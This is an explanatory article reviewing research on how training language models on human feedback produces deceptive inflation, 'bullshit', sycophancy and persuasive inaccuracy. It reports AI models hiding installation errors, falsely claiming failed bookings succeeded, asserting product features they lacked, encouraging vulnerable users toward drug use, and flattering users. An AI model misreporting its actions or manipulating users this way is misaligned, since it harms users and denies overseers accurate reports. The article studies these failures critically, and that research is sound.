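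These numbers are invented, but the structure is theirs. A successful installation is worth 10 points to the user and happens half the time. A failure with a visible error message is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user does not learn that something is broken. Skipping the installation is worth 0.

A successful installation always shows up in the log. An empty log could mean the agent skipped the job, or that it failed and hid the error. If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25%, the evaluator values an empty log at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

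| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

A reward model that learned perfectly from this evaluator's choices would teach the agent to hide errors because that looks best to the evaluator, even though showing them is best for the user. If the evaluator instead put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, an empty log would look worse than an error message, and the agent would do better by showing its errors.

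Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* as the amount by which an outcome looks better to the evaluator than it is, and the *underestimation error* as the amount by which it looks worse. Averaged over everything a model does, the quantities are related by

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

For the agent that hides errors, this gives 4.5 = 3 + 1.5 − 0.

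Their main theorem compares the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator with the behaviour that is actually best, assuming that neither is best by both standards. The best-looking behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so the gap between the two values is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking behaviour must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

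Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for an increase in both overestimation and apparent value. The hidden error messages are an example. In *overjustification*, a model lowers underestimation at the expense of true value by spending too much effort proving that it did good work. Scott Emmons, a coauthor, illustrated both with his childhood chores when he spoke to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. A child overjustifies if he keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents notice, because the detour slows the cleaning and gets in the way of the television.

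Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's mental processes, so behaviour counts as deceptive even if the agent found it by trial and error. The theory therefore has no bearing on honesty as defined earlier, since it applies whether or not the agent has any internal record of the failed installation.

If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the overestimation error in the experiments by Wen and colleagues is the share of all answers that are wrong but win approval. This share rose by about 14 percentage points in the programming run, which accounts for almost the entire increase in approval. The pattern looks like deceptive inflation, but the theorem compares the behaviour RLHF rewards most with the best possible behaviour, whereas Wen and colleagues compared a model with its own starting point.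 A starting model that already hid its errors could hide them less after RLHF if its evaluators were suspicious enough.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons and that the same facts always produce the same log. The evaluator is assumed to judge each log by its expected value, with only the random variation in choices that the Bradley–Terry formula allows. These idealisations mostly favour RLHF, since real evaluators also make careless mistakes.

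The assumption about the evaluator's beliefs, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to hide errors. The evaluator in the example keeps the estimate of 25% however often the agent hides its errors. An evaluator who discovered this would treat every empty log as a failure and value it at −4. The apparent value of hiding errors would then drop to 3, its true value, and the incentive would disappear. In practice, evaluators may become more suspicious as they catch a model hiding errors, but they have little reason to if they rarely catch it.

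Lang and colleagues also tested whether training could correct for what the evaluator does not see. In four small simulations, the system trained with ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action every time. When they built the evaluator's beliefs into reward learning, the system chose the right action in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It is unrealistic to expect to know a real person's beliefs exactly, and even exact knowledge would not always be enough. If two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, no number of comparisons can reveal which one they would prefer if they knew all the facts.

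*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that even an ideal assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person observes. This can hold even when the person acts optimally, and even when the assistant has an otherwise equivalent action that doesn't interfere. Missing information alone therefore doesn't prove that the assistant was pursuing the wrong goal, and penalising every action that limits what people can see would be too strict.

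The problem persists under other training algorithms because the fault is in the scores. Lang and colleagues show that their result extends to DPO, which trains directly on people's choices. Best-of-n would also have the same problem. If every attempted installation failed, a program that used this evaluator's scores to pick the best of several logs would choose an empty log over one containing the error message.

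## Does the model lose track of the truth or stop reporting it?

A model that recommends the wrong television may have misread the specifications, or it may have read them correctly and described them falsely. If training damaged the model's knowledge, the developer has to restore it, but if the knowledge is intact, a better reward might be enough to make the model report it. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment cannot show which happened, because the code often did not give the model the facts. Other researchers put the facts in the prompt, rewarded the model for satisfying its users, and compared its claims with the information it had.

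### A shop assistant with the product list

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) uses a simulated online shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see only the prices of three options. The assistant, a language model, also has a list of each option's features. The researchers varied whether the list gave the cheapest option's entry for the wanted feature as present, absent or not specified. They chose the cheapest option because good news about it pleases the customer most. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, which made 3,600 conversations, and another language model sorted the assistant's claims.

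The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF based on customers' immediate satisfaction. They came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by many of the same researchers. In that training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers instead of humans and chose the more satisfying of two conversations.

The results for Llama-3-8b, before → after training, were as follows.

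| Feature in the list | Assistant claims it is present | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

After training, the assistant usually claimed that the product had the feature, whatever the list said. When the list did not specify the feature, the claim could be true by chance, but the assistant had no basis for it. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, with the rate of these claims rising from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

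The share of Llama-3-8b's claims that matched the list fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three conditions. But the model became more accurate about products that did have the feature, so a developer who tested it only on those products would have seen an improvement.

Liang and colleagues measured the link between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the claims have no relation to the facts) to 1 (the facts determine the claims completely). It compares the table with the one an assistant would produce if it ignored the list. Before training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present in 40% of all conversations, so ignoring the list would have given 40% in every row. The actual figures were 87.5%, 20.9% and 11.8%. After training, the overall share was 83% and the three rows were much closer to it, so V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

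The link weakened but did not disappear. The trained assistant said a feature was absent in 25.8% of the cases where it was absent, compared with 1.2% of the cases where it was present, so some information from the list was still reaching its answers.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that training inflates claims more when the truth is unknown than when it is unfavourable, but this depends on how one measures the increase. Claims about unspecified features rose by 64 percentage points and those about absent features by 56, and the increase was also larger for unspecified features in a statistical test based on odds. However, claims about absent features rose by a larger multiple, almost sixfold compared with fourfold.

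### Comparing claims with beliefs

The table shows that the assistant's claims came to match the list less closely, but the assistant might also have become worse at reading the list. To check this, the researchers separately asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether the option had the feature (1 for yes, 2 for no) and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief.

They then built an index of how little the model's claims depend on these beliefs. They named it the Bullshit Index after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth. A liar differs from a bullshitter in this sense because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth. The formula is

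index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

r = (average belief behind "yes" claims − average belief behind "no" claims) / (standard deviation of all beliefs) × √(q(1 − q)),

and q is the share of "yes" claims.

Suppose a model's beliefs that each of four products has a feature are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the model claims that the first three products have the feature and the last doesn't, its average belief is 0.63 for the "yes" claims and 0.1 for the "no" claim. Dividing the difference by 0.4 gives 1.33, and multiplying by √(0.75 × 0.25) gives a correlation of 0.58. The index is therefore 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

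| Claims about the four products | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

A sincere model and a consistent liar both score 0 on the index, and their correlations differ only in sign. A model that claims the feature for every product has no score, because a correlation requires some variation in the claims. This gap is a problem because training pushed the shop assistant towards that pattern. The index also doesn't measure whether the beliefs are correct, so it is closer to a measure of honesty than of truthfulness.

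RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). After training, the assistant claimed features more often, especially where its measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues infer that the model had mainly become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it.

That inference depends on how well the researchers measured belief. The "belief" is another answer from the same finetuned model, so training that changes the model's answers to customers may also change its answers to the researchers. Its probability for "1" can depend on the wording or the order of the options as well as on the product. The question also has no option for a feature that the list leaves unspecified, so a probability near 50% could reflect uncertainty about the feature or just no preference between the two digits. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities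 may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. Still, the trained model claimed the feature for some products even though it gave them a low probability of having it, which a general tendency to answer "yes" to everything would not explain.

The index is less informative in the team's tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These used scenarios from BullshitEval, a collection of 2,400 situations in which an assistant plays a role such as car salesperson or financial adviser. The paper reports index values of 0.987 and 0.952, close to the maximum, but its reported correlations of −0.13 and −0.48 would give 0.87 and 0.52. One set of numbers must be wrong, perhaps by a decimal place. The researchers also used only scenarios with an unfavourable fact to disclose. If a model believed and disclosed every such fact, its beliefs and statements would barely vary, leaving little basis for a correlation, so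 a high index on this set is weak evidence of indifference.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Instead of relying on a model's answers, researchers can examine its internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It compares each pretrained model with one version that received only supervised finetuning and another that went through its developer's full training.

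Researchers gave the models simple statements, some true and some false, such as "The city of New York is in the United States". They averaged the models' internal activity for the true statements and subtracted the average for the false ones. The difference is a *truthfulness direction*, and a probe can classify a new statement by how far the model's activity for it points in that direction.

A probe built on the pretrained Llama model also worked on the fully trained version. The researchers tested it on six sets of statements, each time building it from the other five, and it classified between 81% and 99% of the statements correctly. It was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than a probe built on the trained model itself, and it was more accurate on three of the six sets. The researchers could also switch the trained model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE" by adding the probe's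 direction to the model's activity, or from "TRUE" to "FALSE" by subtracting it. The pretrained model's direction did this about as well as the trained model's own.

Du and colleagues next looked for where the models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement, copied its activity at one layer and token into a run on a false statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The locations that affected the answer were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models. Copying activity from the pretrained model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

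Unlike truthfulness, the models' refusal of harmful requests did change internally during training. Removing the trained Llama model's own *refusal direction* cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the pretrained model's refusal direction left them at 95%. The method can therefore detect a change, which makes the stability of the truthfulness direction more convincing.

The models in this study, however, had gone through general training, not training on customer satisfaction. They also had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" after four worked examples, so the direction may partly reflect which word the model is about to write. A signal that distinguishes true statements about cities need not affect what a model writes to a customer about televisions. It is also unclear how far a signal for simple facts extends to harder judgements, since Wen and colleagues' probe did barely better than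 guessing at detecting wrong outputs. A more direct test would apply the same probe to the shop-assistant models before and after their training.

Some results from the shop assistants suggest that training harmed more than their reports to customers. On HaluEval, which asks a model whether a given answer contains made-up content, Liang and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8b on immediate satisfaction lowered its accuracy from 57% to 50% on question answering and from 58% to 51% on summaries. These are yes-or-no judgements, so the model went from slightly better than guessing to about the same as guessing. It may have become worse at spotting errors, or it may have learned to approve of products and then started approving of answers too. Average accuracy on a broader set of hallucination tests hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.43, so any general loss of knowledge was small.

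### Different answers for different users

If a model gives one user a sound answer and another a harmful one, ignorance is probably not the reason. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They collected its conversations with users played by language models, trained it on those users' thumbs up or down, and repeated the process with the updated model.

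In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error. The trained assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or carry on as though it had never tried to book. The error message was in the model's input, so the false claims did not come from missing information. The setting resembles Lang and colleagues' installation example.

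In another setting, simulated users asked for support with a problem such as the temptation to use drugs. Some rewarded encouragement to give in, and others rewarded responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still advising the rest appropriately. The researchers had described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the result held when the descriptions omitted these traits.

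Williams and colleagues then asked a trained model to reason in writing before replying, which it had not done during training. It nearly always argued that encouragement was good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's situation to support that argument. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". A model that was only hiding what it knew might have written down the responsible advice and then withheld it. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reaches an answer, but these examples suggest that losing track of the truth and failing to report it are not the only possibilities. A model can be given the relevant facts, give sound advice to most people, and still produce distorted reasoning where the reward favoured a harmful reply.

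Standard tests often missed the change. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the starting model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect because it doesn't require a false claim.

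### Misleading without a false claim

Counting true and false claims would also miss much of the misleading language in the simulated shop. In one example, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, Llama-3-8b named the two suitable vacuums and correctly gave the cheaper one's price as $302. After training, it recommended a $268 vacuum as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the list didn't specify its filter type.

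Liang and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of literally true statements to mislead. They also looked for *empty rhetoric* (fluent text with no substance), *weasel words* (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) and *unverified claims* (confident assertions without evidence). A language model checked each reply for all four. In the shop, training made them all more common, by between 26.8% (weasel words) and 57.8% (paltering). On BullshitEval, which the assistants had not been trained on, the increases were about 8% to 10%.

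People often disagreed about what belongs in these categories. The researchers had 1,200 participants judge replies from 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of reply and category. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The model judge matched the majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, but a majority verdict is weak evidence when agreement is this low. When at least 80% of participants agreed, the judge matched them every time.

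In a follow-up, 300 participants accepted the judge's verdicts 89% to 96% of the time, but they had read its explanations first, which the researchers note probably influenced them. The figures for the four categories are therefore much weaker evidence than those for false claims about features, which anyone can check against the product list.

The team also estimated how much each category harmed customers. They scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest available. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points, about the same as unverified claims. After training, it was associated with a loss of 0.89, while the figure for unverified claims hardly changed. These are only correlations among simulated customers, but they fit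 the vacuum cleaner example, in which a customer who trusts the assistant buys a product that may be useless to them.

Prompting, like RLHF, can produce such language. When the researchers prompted released models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, all four categories generally became more common.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A customer who rates the assistant right after the conversation rewards it for raising expectations. Liang and colleagues proposed delaying the rating until the customer knows the outcome. Letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, uses a language model to simulate the outcome after the customer decides what to buy. An evaluator compares the conversations only after this simulation.

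The assistant can influence what the customer expects but not the product's features. The simulator can work from the product information without the assistant's sales pitch, so although it may still make mistakes, the assistant can't get a better rating by skewing them in its favor.

The researchers also derived a limit on the error that remains when an evaluator sees only part of the future. Suppose each later consequence counts for a fraction γ of the one before it, and the evaluator sees N steps ahead. When the evaluator compares two ways of behaving, the unseen consequences can distort the difference in their value by at most

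γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that span one point, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 1.1 points with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 points with 50. The result assumes that the evaluator sees the actual consequences, which a simulation can only approximate.

In tests with simulated customers, Llama-2-7b trained with PPO on immediate ratings earned a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of the customers' purchases was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative value, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that did not meet their needs, which was worse for them than buying nothing. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average value to 0.18. DPO produced a similar pattern, although the average value with immediate ratings was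 less negative, at −0.51.

Two hundred people then used Llama-3-8b assistants trained with DPO to shop for a product with hidden features. They rated the assistant, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again.

| Ratings used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Value of the choice | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
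| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people could not tell during the conversation which assistant was misleading them. Real people gave these ratings and made the choices, but Llama-3.1-70B gave the ratings used to train both assistants. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with replies prepared in advance. It also did not test the starting model, so it shows that hindsight training was better than training on immediate ratings, but not how either changed real customers' experience compared with that model.

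The researchers checked the simulated ratings by having 30 people judge each of ten other pairs of conversations. The majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten. Ten pairs are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it on all ten in about 6% of such tests.

Hindsight training also helped outside the shop, raising Llama-3-8b's average accuracy on the broader hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50. On HaluEval, the model did slightly better than the starting model instead of falling to the level of guessing. This makes it less likely that RL finetuning on ratings necessarily harms a model's grasp of facts, since the effect depended on when the evaluator gave the rating.

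People who rate an assistant after seeing the outcome can still miss a false claim if the outcome doesn't expose it. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant described a $950 model as the only suitable one, although the list included a $770 model that also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have the racks. A customer who learns only whether their own purchase has adjustable racks has no reason to lower the rating. The researchers used this limited form of hindsight in the study with people, and also tested a version that reveals all the relevant information.

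### From simulated customers to real users

Training a model to win sales or votes rewards it for changing what people do, not just for satisfying them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The problem appeared even when the models were explicitly told to remain truthful.

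The increases in deception are relative, so their absolute size depends on the starting level. A 188.6% rise could take disinformation from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58. But in all three settings, competitive performance improved modestly while misleading content increased by a larger percentage.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

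According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-based reward. OpenAI's account also includes no accuracy measurements that could show whether the model's knowledge had changed.

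Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial's measures included thumbs up and down, and training had rewarded the model for the same kind of feedback, so good results partly showed that the training had worked as designed and were not an independent check on whether the model had improved. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when user trials look good.

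## Does making a model more persuasive make it less accurate?

The simulated shop rewarded assistants for satisfying customers, which they could do by overstating a product's features. Other researchers have tried to increase persuasion itself, measured as belief change, and have checked the models' claims one by one. The largest of these projects, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*), found that most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But the persuasion training it tested did not include RL, and persuasion and accuracy rise together in some of its figures.

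### Political conversations with 19 models

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 adults in the UK took part in three online experiments. Some joined more than one, so the total across the experiments was 76,977 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 positions and 19 models, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

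GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Claims were counted as accurate if they scored above 50, and 81% of them met that threshold. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the automated ones. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this test cannot show whether the automated scores were equally reliable for the other models.

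### Selection, imitation and an undisclosed update

Hackenburg and colleagues call their most successful training method "reward modeling". They finetuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and a program sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This is best-of-n sampling, so it didn't change the persuading model's weights.

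They also tried supervised finetuning, in which open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The table compares the effects of both methods with that of an OpenAI update to GPT-4o.

| Change | Models | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best of 12 or more replies | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
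| Imitating persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Update from August 2024 to March 2025 version | GPT-4o | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Selecting among candidate replies increased persuasion by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points, but made roughly one more claim in every 45 inaccurate. In finished commercial models, it increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. This is consistent with other researchers' finding that outputs become less varied after preference training.

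Imitation made the open models more accurate, although the examples came from conversations chosen only for their persuasive effect. One possible reason is that many came from GPT-4o, whose claims may have been more accurate than those of open models with light chat training. The two methods did not interfere with each other's effect on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy also add up, a model that received both would have gained about 2.6 points in persuasion and 2.7 points in accuracy. A developer who wants a more persuasive model may therefore be able to offset the loss of accuracy with separate training.

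The GPT-4o update had by far the largest drop in accuracy, but it is the weakest evidence about the cause, because Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed between the versions. RL on human feedback, new data or other training may have contributed. The newer version came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users, so the company was changing the model's conversational style around that time. Newer models were not always more accurate in other comparisons either. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

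When the researchers compared open models of different sizes that had all received the same chat training, the larger models were more persuasive and made a higher share of accurate claims. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.83 points of persuasion. A model that knows more can presumably find more good evidence for a position. So greater persuasiveness does not by itself reduce accuracy, and the effect depends on what makes the model more persuasive.

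### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of the loss of accuracy to *information density*, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly gave models one of eight prompts, some of which asked for stories, appeals to the listener's moral values or questions about the listener's views. The most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence, and it moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

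The information prompt, which told models to use facts and evidence, also lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share of accurate claims was 62% with the information prompt and 78% without it. If we take 25 and 10 as the numbers of claims, a conversation contained about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones with the information prompt, compared with about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones without it.

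These figures also allow a rough estimate of the extra claims' accuracy. If the first 10 claims were equally accurate under both kinds of prompt, about 8 of them were accurate, which leaves about 8 accurate claims among the 15 extra ones, or roughly half. A natural explanation is that the model runs out of well-established evidence for a position and, because it must keep producing facts, adds details it has little basis for.

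The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most effective models, prompts, selection and personal information about the listener. Persuasion would rise to 15.9 points. The models would make 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. Each conversation would therefore contain nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

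The number of claims explains only part of the gain in persuasion. With the open models, selecting the best of 12 replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The 0.30 figure comes from a comparison of prompts and may not apply exactly to selected replies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reward model also selected for other features of persuasive replies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models that developers had already finetuned.

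A later experiment tested the explanation by making an AI's replies shorter and slower. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and were more persuasive than every human group. The researchers then limited an AI to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. It made about 12 claims per conversation, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI.

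The limits changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so the test does not isolate the effect of information density. But listeners' ratings of the slower AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less for empathy and enjoyment, as one would expect if the lost claims were responsible. Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

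### Do the false claims do the persuading?

A model could make more false claims because false claims persuade people, or because it makes more claims of every kind and some are false. Hackenburg and colleagues tested these possibilities in two ways in the *Science* study. In one condition, they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so this amount of fabrication is unlikely to have made the model much more persuasive.

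However, the instruction added only about one inaccurate claim in every 40, either because the model mostly ignored it or because the ordinary prompt already led to many of the same errors. We can therefore learn little from this result about a model that invents most of its evidence.

The researchers' other test used the averages from all the conditions in each experiment to fit an equation of the form

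belief change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims).

Because the equation already includes the total number of claims, c measures how persuasion changes when an inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one. It would be positive if inaccurate claims were more persuasive, but no experiment found a significantly positive value. The researchers did not randomly assign the numbers of true and false claims, and conditions with more claims also tended to have more inaccurate ones, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, both tests suggest that the false claims were a by-product of the search for more material.

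The comparison with human experts suggests the same. Across its 13 conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 compared with 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction). If only accurate claims had persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally strongly.

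Training a model to be more persuasive can make it less accurate even if people respond equally to true and false claims. In that case, rewarding belief change doesn't discourage false claims, so accuracy depends on whatever else shapes the model's replies. Any pressure to produce more claims can then lower accuracy, and the reward won't counteract it.

### What listeners notice

The people who talked to the AI systems and human experts mostly could not recognise false claims and discount them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' ratings of whether the speaker had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

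People might do better with an assistant after seeing it make mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to use false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether the students still trusted it.

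When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they became more cautious about an unreliable assistant. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 61% of them if its previous four answers had been wrong, compared with 95% if they had been correct. Without this feedback, its record made almost no difference: it persuaded 89% after four wrong answers and 90% after four correct ones. The students were least sure of their own answers to these questions, so they had little basis for disputing the assistant's arguments.

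Jones and colleagues then had the assistant argue for the wrong answer on questions that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave it up if the assistant had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong four times in a row, a difference that was not statistically significant.

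True claims did have an advantage in students' first conversations, which were about questions they had answered confidently. In the first two experiments combined, the assistant succeeded in 84% of these conversations when it argued against the student for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. The advantage disappeared on questions where students were unsure, which are also the questions on which people are most likely to seek advice.

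The participants were students who had short conversations, so the exact rates may not carry over to other users. But the benefit of feedback is consistent with the results from the simulated shop, where delayed ratings produced better assistants than immediate ratings did.

### Telling a persuader to stay accurate

If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a developer could replace every false claim with a true one without making the model less persuasive, as long as enough true claims support the position. PersuaBot, a chatbot from 2024, took roughly this approach by having a language model draft a persuasive reply and then replacing unsupported claims in the draft with retrieved facts. Its tests covered donation requests, recommendations and health advice, where a persuader can often find real evidence.

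*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a much harder case. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so whether a model's conclusion was true usually depended on which side it argued.

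The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version that the researchers had trained further to remove nearly all of its safeguards, another used the standard model, and the third used the standard model with an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The table shows the change in belief on a 0–100 scale and the share of claims that the fact-checking model scored below 40 out of 100.

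| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

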